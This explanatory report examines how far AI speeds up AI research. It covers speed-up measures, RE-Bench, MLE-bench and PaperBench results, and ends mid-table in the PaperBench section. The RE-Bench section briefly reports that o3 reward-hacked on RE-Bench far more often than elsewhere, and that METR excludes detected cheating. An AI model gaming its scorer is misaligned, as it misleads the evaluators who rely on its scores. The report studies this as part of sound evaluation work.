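# How much AI speeds up AI development: research-engineering benchmarks and frontier labs' own figures

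## What research engineers do and what a speed-up can mean

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Their staff now use those models to write code, run experiments and adjust training for the next ones. How much this speeds up AI development matters because the effect could feed on itself, with each better model helping people build the next one sooner. The labs are aiming for this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028 (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). But "speed-up" can refer to several quantities, and understanding how they differ requires knowing what people at a lab do all day.

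### How a frontier model is made

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Training runs text through the model and adjusts the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Further training gets it to follow instructions and to work as an agent, acting over many steps by running code and using tools. AI R&D is all the work that produces better models, from choosing ideas to training and testing. Most of it is a search for better ways to build and train models, such as a different network design, a better mix of data, or a training procedure that gets more out of the same chips. Researchers can seldom predict whether a change will help, so they run experiments.

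A model uses an operation called attention to relate each word in a text to the others, and the computation this requires grows steeply as texts get longer. A researcher might suspect, for example, that the model could skip most of those pairs of words and lose little, an approach called sparse attention. Having the idea may take an afternoon. The researcher then writes the code, swaps it into a small existing model, gathers data for training and testing, and debugs the first version. Small models take little enough computation to train many times. If the change works in them, the team tries it on larger models, where new problems tend to appear, and it may end up in the long training run that produces the lab's next release. Staff watch such a run for signs of failure and sometimes step in. Afterwards they test the model, read its outputs and argue about whether the improvement is real,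 which usually suggests the next thing to try.

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. They described moving back and forth between the stages rather than working through them in order, with a bug or an odd result setting off a small investigation inside the larger one. Six of the eight stressed how much a project depends on its initial planning, though their descriptions suggest that planning takes little time compared with engineering and debugging. One interviewee estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. Another organized training jobs by hand in a spreadsheet and consulted the scheduler's documentation to submit them.

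Research engineering is the practical side of AI development. It includes writing training code, running and debugging experiments, and making models train or run faster. Owen separates building the first working version of an experiment from reworking a mature system to improve something measurable, such as its speed. People who work on large-scale experiments also have to allocate computing power and track down network and hardware faults, tasks that those who work at small scale barely mentioned.

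### Sixty tasks, rated for automation

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a finer breakdown. O\*NET is a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. Economists use it to study automation, but its entries are too broad to help much here. The first task listed for computer and information research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could cover nearly anything an AI engineer does.

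Epoch's version has more than sixty tasks in six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Research engineering falls mostly under Build and Run. Run covers watching training and test runs and restoring them when they go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working and busy, and keeping the systems that serve finished models to users stable. The compilers split a task when they thought AI might take over parts of it at very different times. They then rated how far current AI automates each task.

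| Rating | What AI contributes to the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Marginal help, such as looking things up or polishing a write-up |
| 2 | Real speed-ups on parts of the task, while a human drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large chunks of the work under close direction; a human makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects and approves |
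| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

The list helps readers interpret other evidence. When a test score rises, they can look up which tasks the test resembles and which it does not cover. The compilers drew up the tasks from a literature review and brainstorming, and they call the scoring quite subjective and the whole exercise a first attempt. They also point out that the job may change as AI takes it over. For example, human researchers write memos to summarize their findings, but AI systems may have other ways to pass on what they learn. A higher rating does not necessarily mean faster work. A task can move from 2 to 4, with AI now doing most of it, and still take as long as before if a human has to check everything.

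### Four quantities that share a name

Task speed-up is how many times faster someone finishes a task with AI than without it. If a script took four hours to write and now takes one, the task speed-up is four. The figure can vary greatly from task to task. People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, where the speed-up is very large but the benefit is small. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. METR (2026) therefore tried to separate gains in speed from gains in value in a survey of AI use at work, where value meant what respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable.

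Code output is the amount of code that a person or company merges in a given time, usually counted in lines. Merged code has been accepted into a company's shared codebase, so throwaway scripts do not count. Output goes up when people code faster, but also when they spend more of the week coding or when AI writes more lines to do the same thing.

Researcher uplift is a broader measure. It is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective output, expressed as if the person did everything that many times faster, including reading, planning and meetings. An uplift of two differs from having twice as many researchers, because adding people doesn't speed up a series of steps that must be done in order.

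R&D acceleration is the factor by which AI raises the pace at which a lab's models improve, with computing power also counted as an input. Researchers supply ideas and code, and chips run the tests. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that each limits how useful the other can be.

A small example shows how far apart these numbers can be. Suppose a project takes 40 hours, of which 20 go to coding and 20 to everything else. AI makes the coding four times faster and changes nothing else. The project now takes 5 + 20 = 25 hours, and 40 / 25 = 1.6. A fourfold task speed-up on half the job has made the whole job 1.6 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, then

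overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* at one half, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 2, because the other 20 hours remain even if coding takes no time. If coding were 80% of the job, the same fourfold gain would make the whole job 2.5 times faster. The result therefore depends a good deal on coding's share, which is not well known. Kwa uses one half because it is roughly the median of what people find reasonable when asked, but is substantially uncertain about it. Modest help with the rest of the job also makes a large difference. If AI made coding four times faster and the other 20 hours 1.3 times faster, the project would take about 20.4 hours. The overall speed-up would be 1.96, nearly as much as from instant coding alone.

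In this example, code output depends on how the researcher uses the 15 hours saved. Starting another project with the same mix of work will raise it to 1.6 times its earlier level, while continuing to code for half of every week will raise it to four times that level, with no more planning or analysis than before. Kwa notes that if extra code were useless without a matching amount of other work, a researcher whose job is half coding would never have reason to more than double code output, however fast the coding became. A larger rise suggests that people have changed how they divide their time, or that the code has become wordier. Economists use production functions, formulas that turn several inputs into one output, to estimate what the added code is worth.

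The lab as a whole also speeds up less than its researchers do. Our researcher has experiments ready sooner, but the lab has no more experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas, so some of them will wait in a queue. On one model that Kwa borrows, the overall pace of progress doubles only when researcher uplift reaches about 3.5. Kwa's estimate that researcher uplift at Anthropic probably exceeds 2 can therefore be true alongside the company's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its pace of progress. A lab can also improve its models faster by buying more chips, and that gain should not be credited to AI. The distinction matters for safety policy because labs set thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed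 an early warning threshold.

### Why the early tests were engineering tests

By 2024 several groups were building tests of AI on research engineering. Engineering was an obvious place to start because it takes up so much of the time spent on research and because a program can often check the result, such as whether code runs or training gets faster. The value of a research idea may take months to show. METR had a further reason for building RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks for both agents and human experts. If agents do much worse than experts who have the same conditions and resources, they probably cannot automate those experts' research. Matching the experts would be weaker evidence that agents can automate it, since an agent could do as well as people on tidy tasks and still be little use in a messy project.

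Owen asked the eight interviewees what it would mean if AI passed such tests, and showed them two that were in development. In one, an agent had to add sparse attention to an existing model, train the model further and measure its performance. In the other, it had to fix a timing bug in code that runs on graphics chips. Six interviewees predicted that an agent able to do one or both kinds of work would substantially affect their own work, such as by automating at least half of their current hours. One of them, who had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, put the figure at 60%.

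By Amdahl's law, if nothing else changes, eliminating half the hours a researcher works on a task makes them twice as fast, and eliminating 60% makes them 2.5 times as fast. So even the interviewees who expected a lot from such agents were describing roughly a doubling, at least for the tasks they had in mind.

The skeptics thought AI might pass the tests but doubted that passing them would save much time. One expected an agent that could implement experiments to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". This person thought that researchers doing something new need to write the code themselves, because they have to keep track of every decision to debug it later, and pointed out that the worst bugs produce wrong results without an error message. Another interviewee said that when an agent reports that a new design failed, the researcher cannot tell whether the design was bad or the agent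 made a mistake. Three thought that computing power might be an obstacle, since a lab could prefer to use its spare chips for experiments and larger models.

These were forecasts that eight people made in 2024 about their own jobs, and only three of them worked or had recently worked at large industry labs. The interviewees agreed that over the following five years automation would center on implementation, such as coding and debugging, and would largely leave choosing hypotheses and analyzing results to people. They disagreed about how far it would go. Two expected agents to carry out experiments from plain-language descriptions within that time, and one thought a coding assistant would improve productivity by 20 to 50% at most. If agents now do this kind of work well but researchers' output has barely increased, the skeptics were right about how much the tests show.

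### What each kind of evidence can answer

Benchmarks give agents fixed tasks and score the results, which can show whether AI can do a piece of work. Chan and colleagues caution that real R&D has vaguer goals, longer timescales and messier feedback, so rising scores may show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's policy research center CSET, goes further and concludes that the existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI R&D. Trials that randomly assign work to be done with or without AI measure task speed-up directly, but only for the people and tasks in the trial. Company records can show how much code staff merged, how they spent their time and how much computing power went to running AI internally. Surveys can cover work that leaves few records, such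 as planning, but they depend on people's own estimates of how much faster they have become. Estimating R&D acceleration requires data from across a whole lab, and labs keep most of that confidential. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let outside evaluators see a large amount of such data, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

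## RE-Bench: agents and human experts on the same engineering tasks

An AI agent's test score is hard to interpret until skilled people have attempted the same tasks. METR built RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) to make that comparison possible. According to *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), none of the few earlier tests of AI R&D was both highly realistic and directly comparable with human performance.

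RE-Bench has seven environments. Each has written instructions, starting files, a machine to work on and a program that measures the result. The tasks are open-ended, so participants improve the measured result as much as they can rather than look for a single right answer. The table follows the descriptions in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Loss measures a model's prediction error, so lower is better.

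| Environment | Task | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a training script run faster without changing what it does | Time to train on 1,000 examples |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a program for a graphics chip that computes running totals | Time to process 100 billion inputs |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose internal table of words is out of order | Loss on web text |
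| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to find the best settings for a much larger one | Loss with the chosen settings, plus the error in predicting it |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that predicts text, without division or exponentiation | Loss on web text |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, into a good chatbot | Share of comparisons won against two other versions of GPT-2 |
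| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write prompts and a harness that help GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

In Optimize LLM Foundry, participants receive a working but slow script for finetuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They have to make the script run faster without changing its behavior. They can edit the code, run it, see how long it took and try again many times in a day.

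The Scaling Law Experiment is closer to research. Before an expensive training run, a lab has to decide how large to make the model and how long to train it. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model gets fewer training steps. Participants must find the best balance for a model trained with 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, but their test runs must stay below 10¹⁶, a fiftieth as many. So they train a range of small models, look for a trend and extrapolate. They submit their settings and a prediction of the loss. The score stays hidden while they work, so they cannot try out answers and keep the best one.

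The machines include H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies use for training. In a study of more than a dozen models, Kwa and colleagues used about 2,000 H100-hours on the RE-Bench environments, roughly equal to one chip running continuously for twelve weeks.

METR modeled the tasks on work that goes into frontier models, then often changed them so that a model could not succeed by repeating a memorized solution. In the talk *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's Beth Barnes gives the ban on division and exponentiation as an example. Ordinary attention uses both operations, so a standard design from a tutorial would break the ban.

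### From seconds and losses to a single scale

METR cannot average seconds, losses and win rates directly, so it converts each result into a normalized score. The starting solution, which participants receive with the task, counts as 0. A strong reference solution that METR prepared in advance counts as 1. When lower numbers are better, the formula is

score = (start − result) / (start − reference)

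For the two environments about running time, METR first takes the logarithm of the time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card (the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks), has figures for a worked example. In Optimize LLM Foundry the starting script took 300 seconds and the reference solution took 94. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the time down to 47 seconds. With natural logarithms,

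score = (ln 300 − ln 47) / (ln 300 − ln 94) = (5.70 − 3.85) / (5.70 − 4.54) ≈ 1.6

If the formula used seconds instead of their logarithms, the same result would score only 253 / 206, or about 1.2. With logarithms, every halving of the time adds about 0.6 points, whether from 300 seconds to 150 or from 94 to 47. That seems reasonable, since the later halving is usually harder to find. Google DeepMind describes the result as double the human baseline, which fits the ratio of the two running times (94 to 47) better than the logarithmic formula.

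A score can exceed 1, because someone may find a better solution than the reference. A score of 0.5 on this task means a running time of about 168 seconds, not that the agent did half the work or succeeds half the time.

### A day of expert work

Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts, about ten per environment. Of these attempts, 82% made a measurable gain (a score above zero), and 24% matched or beat the reference solution (a score of 1). The tasks are therefore feasible in eight hours but difficult, and an agent that scores 1 has done better than most of the experts.

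METR told the experts to get the highest score they could in the time allowed, and paid bonuses for good results. Across all its task sets, the people METR hires for such comparisons average about five years of relevant experience. Kwa and colleagues point out that the RE-Bench experts were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. The human baseline therefore reflects the performance of people with access to the AI tools of the time.

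### Best-of-k and the time budget

Each expert attempt was one eight-hour session. An agent can work that way too, but its operators can also stop it, reset the machine and start again. In preliminary results that Barnes presented in 2024, people started slowly but kept improving, and looked likely to improve further with more time. Agents that worked for the full eight hours leveled off. METR then split the agents' eight hours into separate 30-minute attempts and counted only the best one. This raised the scores a lot, and more for a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for the older one.

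In this method, called best-of-k, researchers run *k* independent attempts and keep the highest score. Barnes suggested that language models tend to go off track or repeat themselves in long runs. Once a model has made a mistake, its later work builds on a confused record, which a fresh start avoids.

Picking the best attempt also helps simply because results vary. If each attempt has a probability *p* of reaching some mark, the best of *k* attempts reaches it with probability

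1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Taking the best of several attempts would help human experts too. Experts matched the reference solution in 24% of single attempts, so the best of four experts would match it about 67% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent and the environments equally hard.

Wijk and colleagues used best-of-k to compare agents and experts at several total time budgets per environment. With two hours, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the top agent with 32. These results are old, but people still cite them, and each ratio needs careful interpretation.

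The two-hour ratio probably exaggerates the agents' lead. People spend much of their first two hours reading and setting up, so their scores are likely to be close to zero, and a small gap then produces a large ratio. RE-Bench also compares the quality of results after a fixed time, whereas a task speed-up compares the time needed for the same result, so a score four times as high doesn't mean that the agents worked four times faster.

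The human score at 32 hours combines separate eight-hour attempts, so it is closer to the best result from four people than to the result of one person working for most of a week. The comparison does show that experts gained more from extra time than the 2024 agents did, even when the agents could restart as often as the budget allowed.

Whether best-of-k is a fair way to score agents depends on the work. Barnes says it needs a clear measure of success, a contained setting and an easy way to start over. Speeding up a piece of code can meet all three conditions, and a lab could run a hundred attempts overnight and keep the fastest program that passes its tests. If a lab instead had models run its whole research organization, an unnoticed mistake could spoil everything built on it. Barnes also saw a case for taking the higher scores seriously, because people at a lab could arrange the work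 around the models so that they gained a good deal even if many attempts failed. They would then have to spend time setting up the tests and checking the winners, which a RE-Bench score leaves out.

### Scores since 2024

Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench to judge whether its models are close to two thresholds in its safety policy. A model reaches the automation threshold if it could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration threshold once people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond the historical rate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so while a model's scores on it remain low, the model is unlikely to accelerate progress meaningfully.

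Google DeepMind left out the chatbot and programming-contest environments because they require internet access. On each of the other five, it ran Gemini 3 Pro 24 times for two hours. It then repeatedly drew 16 of those runs at random and took the best score in each draw to estimate performance with a total budget of 32 hours. For the Scaling Law Experiment, it averaged the runs instead, because the agent cannot see its score there and so could not pick the best of 16 answers to submit.

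Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the earlier Gemini 2.5 models on three of the five tasks and roughly doubled their scores on the other two, Optimize LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment. Its average score was 1.04. By February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached an average of 1.27 in Deep Think mode, which reasons for longer. An agent with 32 hours could thus beat METR's reference solution on average, while only a quarter of the expert attempts had beaten it in eight hours.

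Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below its alert threshold, the level at which it would look more closely at whether the model had crossed one of the two lines. The model card has no number for that threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how much further the score would have to rise. The original argument is also weaker now, because it relied on low scores and an average of 1.27 is not low. To rule out substantial acceleration now, the company needs evidence about the parts of research that RE-Bench leaves out.

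Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives pass rates rather than normalized scores for many more models, using METR's own test runs. METR counts a run as a pass if it reaches the average score of experts who spent seven to nine hours on the task, which is probably easier than matching the reference solution in most environments. Each run counts separately, rather than only the best of several.

| Model | Year of release | Pass rate |
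|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 2024 | 9% |
| o3 | 2025 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 97% |

Gemini 3 Pro passed about a third of METR's runs, yet its average in Google DeepMind's tests was slightly above the reference solution. Best-of-k scoring could account for most of this difference. If every run had a 35% chance of passing, the best of 16 would pass about 99.9% of the time. In practice the chance varies by task, and repetition doesn't help with a task the model never passes. The two organizations also used different sets of tasks and possibly different harnesses.

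The low figure for GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to explain, since it is below the older GPT-5's. RE-Bench has only seven environments, so a bad result on one or two changes the total considerably. A LessWrong commenter made this point in 2025 in *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, after OpenAI's o3 did worse than other models on five RE-Bench tasks. Cheating may also play a part. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on a broader set of software tasks. METR excludes the cases it detects from its reported scores, so a low pass rate may partly reflect cheating rather than weak engineering ability.

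RE-Bench can still separate weaker models from stronger ones, but a model better than Claude Opus 4.6 could improve on its pass rate by at most three percentage points. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes the expanded set of tasks METR uses to estimate time horizons as nearly saturated. Normalized scores have no such ceiling and could separate models for somewhat longer, though a training script can only run so fast on a given machine.

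### How the tasks differ from work at a lab

Since agents now match experts on these tasks, RE-Bench's value as evidence depends on how closely the tasks resemble the rest of research engineering. The most obvious difference is the automatic scoring, which makes the comparison between people and agents clean but restricts METR to problems that a program can score and removes much of the need to decide what is worth doing. In most of the environments, participants can also quickly see whether a change has helped. Kwa and colleagues found that, without such feedback, the models they tested often could not tell whether their solution was correct. Two of the hardest tasks for their length required agents to work out a hidden function, with a penalty for every probe.

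Models have also improved on tasks without instant feedback. Gemini 3 Pro made one of its two large gains on the Scaling Law Experiment, where the score is hidden and Google DeepMind averaged all the runs, so the gain is hard to explain by trial and error against the scorer or by the selection of lucky attempts. Kwa and colleagues compared tidier and messier tasks across METR's wider collection and found that models did worse on the messier ones, even after allowing for task length, but improved on both kinds at a similar rate.

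Labs can train models on automatically scored problems by having them try many times and reinforcing the attempts that score well. Barnes expected this to bring single attempts up to the level that best-of-k had reached. In the LessWrong discussion *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, one commenter guessed that models would therefore improve about twice as fast on well-defined tasks, including RE-Bench, as on more realistic work. If that is right, rising scores overstate how quickly agents are becoming useful for more realistic work.

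The tasks are also self-contained, so a newcomer can understand one from its instructions, whereas an engineer at a lab works in a large codebase and knows its history. That knowledge saves a lot of time. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors several real problems from one of METR's codebases, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The sample was small and the work was ordinary software maintenance, but the result suggests that an agent could match the RE-Bench experts, who were all new to the tasks, and still be well behind a lab's staff on the staff's own code.

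Finally, eight hours is short for research. Lab projects can run for months, during which people have to notice that an early result was wrong, drop an approach or change the question. The RE-Bench experts were still improving when their time ran out, so their scores do not show how far they would have got in a week. Google DeepMind's 32-hour budget does not test an agent on longer work either, because it consists of sixteen two-hour runs that each start from the beginning.

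## MLE-bench and PaperBench: data-science competitions and replicating papers

RE-Bench has only seven tasks. OpenAI built two tests with more varied material. MLE-bench consists of 75 past machine-learning competitions, so agents' scores can be compared with those of the human contestants. PaperBench consists of 20 research papers, and agents have to replicate the experiments from the text.

### Competitions with a human leaderboard

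Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. An organizer publishes data and a measure of success, and contestants train models to predict things such as the breed of a dog in a photograph or the fare for a taxi ride. Contestants get the right answers for the training examples but not for the test examples, and Kaggle ranks them by how well their predictions match the hidden answers.

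To build *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 finished competitions, dropped the community-run ones and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75 that seemed relevant to present-day engineering. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of these, in two to ten hours for 38, and in more than ten hours for 15, excluding model training time.

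Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends, so the researchers had to make new tests for most competitions, usually by setting aside 10% of the public training data and hiding its answers from the agent. In the dog-breed competition, human contestants had 10,222 labeled photographs to learn from and 10,357 to identify. An agent in MLE-bench learns from about 9,200 of the labeled photographs and has to identify the other thousand or so. OpenAI then ranks the agent's score against human scores on the original test, which is fair only if the two tests are about equally hard. The researchers checked that a sample submission scored similarly on both, and they expected the comparison to be more reliable on average than for any single competition.

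Agents win medals under Kaggle's own rules, which depend on how many teams took part.

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 teams |

In a competition with 1,500 teams, for example, an agent must place in the top 150 to win bronze and the top 13 to win gold. The main MLE-bench score, the medal rate, is the share of attempts that earn a medal of any color. A score of 100% would be extraordinary, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 Kaggle competitions. But a bronze can mean beating 60% of the teams in a small competition or 90% in a large one, and an agent that just misses a medal scores zero, the same as one that submitted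 nothing. Some later studies therefore also report the agent's average percentile, the share of leaderboard entries that it beat.

### The results of 2024

In the first experiments, agents had 24 hours and one modest graphics chip per competition. They could check that their predictions were in a valid format, but not how well they scored. The best combination of model and harness was OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, which was designed for Kaggle competitions. It had a medal rate of 16.9%, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o in the same harness.

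Many attempts went wrong because agents overloaded the machine's memory, submitted invalid files without using the format checker, or stopped within minutes although they had a whole day. GPT-4o did about as well with no graphics chip as with two, and the researchers found no sign in the logs they read that it had tried to use the second chip.

Allowing o1-preview eight attempts at each competition instead of one raised its medal rate on MLE-bench from 16.9% to 34.1%. If every competition had been equally hard, with a 16.9% chance of a medal on each attempt, it would have won at least one medal in about 77% of them (1 − (1 − 0.169)⁸). Instead, it kept winning medals in much the same competitions, and in many of the others eight attempts were no better than one. Reaching 34.1% also requires someone to pick out the winning attempt, which in a real competition would mean knowing the hidden answers.

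### Scores in 2026

By February 2026, a system called Disarray was among the top systems on the public leaderboard, with a medal rate of 77.8% across all 75 competitions, according to OpenAI's *mle bench*, the page that hosts the test's code and results. Disarray combined four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Another system, LoongFlow, reached 62.7% with a single model, Gemini 3 Flash.

The leaderboard has a column for known leakage, and both entries have a tick in it. Leakage usually means that information about the hidden answers has reached the agent, so these scores may be too high. Some of the competitions also have leaks. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, identified faults in four of the 30 competitions they used. In one, agents had to outline structures in kidney images, and the correct outlines were in the folder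 of test files. Two others also exposed answers, and the fourth lacked data that contestants had originally received. The maintainers had documented the faults but put off fixing them because a fix would have invalidated earlier leaderboard entries. Three leaky competitions out of 75 can add at most four percentage points, far too little to explain the rise since 2024, though the 45 competitions outside the study could also have leaks.

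Newer systems also tend to use more computing power. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta (2026) gave their agent eight H200 chips for 24 hours per competition, or 192 chip-hours. The 2024 agents had 24 chip-hours on a much weaker chip. The Meta agent beat an average of 81.5% of leaderboard entries across 30 competitions, compared with 72.7% for the strongest earlier agent. It was already ahead after 24 chip-hours, so the extra chip time accounts for only part of its lead.

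### The model and the harness

Published systems differ in model, harness and hardware, so their scores do not show which of these made the difference. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired the four faulty competitions, then ran several harnesses with the same models, hardware and 24-hour limit. Their own harness, Malena, is deliberately simple. The model works in one long session in which it can read and write files and run commands. If it stops early, the software sends it a message with the time left and a prompt to continue. The other harnesses are more complex. MLEvolve, for example, keeps a tree of candidate programs and uses a formula to choose which one the model should improve next.

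| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | not run |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | not run | 20.0% | 22.2% | not run |

The medal rate depends heavily on the model. In the same plain harness, it rises from 17.8% with Gemma 4 31B, the weakest of the four, to 62.5% with GLM 5.2. The harness matters too, but mostly because a poorly matched one can lower a strong model's score. None of the elaborate harnesses significantly beat the plain one with Kimi K3 or GLM 5.2. With Gemma, MLEvolve clearly improved the average percentile, though the difference in medals could be due to chance. The improvement apparently came from giving a weak model a procedure that a strong one can devise without help.

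The researchers also added and removed parts of the harness one at a time. The largest gain came from letting the model explore the data and run code directly. Previously, it could only write a script, which the harness ran before sending back any error. Once models could run their own code, four different strategies for searching through candidate solutions gave statistically indistinguishable results. Teams of agents did no better. On 14 of the harder competitions, the medal rate was 55.7% for a single agent, 52.4% for three working separately, and 33.3% for three that could message each other. Simple aids were more useful. On a set of 29 competitions, removing the tools for background jobs and for checking the remaining time and hardware use cut the medal rate from 59.4% to 50.6%.

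*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) emphasizes the opposite point, that one model can perform very differently depending on the harness. The GLM 5.2 results also show this, with scores spanning 38 percentage points. Both findings can be true if a harness can easily keep a strong model from using its ability but can add little to that ability. In 2024, GPT-4o's medal rate ranged from 0.8% to 8.7% depending on the harness, so some early scores probably understated what the models could do.

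There are two reasons for caution about the comparison. The researchers built Malena themselves and may have tuned it better than its rivals, although they fixed bugs in some of the other harnesses and tried alternative settings. They also tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the results do not include the strongest commercial ones. Nobody in these studies ran o1-preview in the plain harness, so we can't say exactly how much of the rise since 2024 came from better models, though the evidence suggests that most of it did.

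Kaggle contestants often have weeks or months, so an agent that wins a medal within 24 hours has finished in less calendar time. GLM 5.2 made most of its progress in the first five to ten hours. A run in the plain harness cost about $12 for the model, plus $24 to $85 for the chip. But we can't calculate a task speed-up from these figures, because the leaderboard doesn't record how many hours the human teams worked.

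### Memorized solutions

The competitions are public, and winners often explain their methods online, so a model may have read those explanations in training. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for signs of this and found that it did no better on competitions whose web pages were more familiar to it, as measured by how well its base model predicted their text. When they rewrote all 75 descriptions to disguise where they came from, GPT-4o's medal rate hardly changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. These checks are reassuring about GPT-4o, but they don't cover models trained later on more of the web.

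Brilliantov and colleagues compared the code from their plain harness with 1,350 public solutions. None of the about 925,000 pairs overlapped enough to suggest copying, a threshold they based on the overlap between solutions written by different people.

However, copied code is the easiest kind of memorization to detect. A model could write entirely new code and still have memorized which approach won. Late in their runs, agents sometimes used pseudo-labeling, a technique popular on Kaggle that adds a model's predictions on unlabeled examples to the training data. A good human contestant would know that technique too, and using it is hardly cheating, but this kind of knowledge may help less with a problem that nobody has written about.

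The same study therefore included 40 tasks based on recent scientific papers, for which there is no public collection of solutions. The plain agent beat the best published result on 21.7% of them with GLM 5.2 and on 26.7% with Kimi K3. These percentages are not comparable with medal rates, which use a different standard, but memorized Kaggle solutions would not explain them.

### How much a competition resembles lab work

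Chan and colleagues chose the competitions to reflect everyday engineering skills at frontier labs, and agents do have to prepare large data sets, manage long training runs and find out why a model performs badly. But a Kaggle organizer has already defined the problem, cleaned the data and chosen the measure of success, which the researchers acknowledge is often part of the job in AI R&D. *FML-bench* (2025), which introduces a rival test, adds that the emphasis on data pipelines and submission formats may distract from the understanding of machine learning itself.

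Competitions also encourage some habits that are less useful in a lab. Toward the end of a run, agents in the harness study spent more of their effort on ensembling, which means averaging the predictions of several models to gain a little accuracy. Ensembling adds almost no expense for a contestant, but a company serving millions of people would have to pay to run every additional model for each use, so it would usually want one better model.

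### Rebuilding experiments from a paper

PaperBench is closer to current AI research. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning chose for talks or spotlight presentations. An agent receives a paper and some clarifications from its authors, and must write all the code from scratch. It may browse the web but may not open the original code or anyone else's replication. The researchers searched the logs for forbidden web addresses and scored 10 of the 646 runs as zero.

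The agent submits its code with a script that runs all the experiments. OpenAI then runs the script on a fresh machine, which separates real results from numbers the agent typed into a file.

Grading follows a rubric that took several weeks per paper to prepare, with help from one of the paper's authors. It has the shape of a tree. The top stands for replicating the paper's main contributions, and each branch divides into smaller requirements until an expert could check one in under 15 minutes. These final requirements are the leaves, and the 20 rubrics have 8,316 of them. Some leaves are about whether the code looks correct, others about whether an experiment ran, and others about whether its result matches the paper. Each leaf scores 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Every level above is a weighted average of the items below it:

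score = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Here *s* is the score of an item and *w* is its weight, which reflects how important it is rather than how hard. Suppose a paper compares a new training method with an old one, then describes a smaller second experiment. An invented rubric might look like this:

| Branch | Leaf | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
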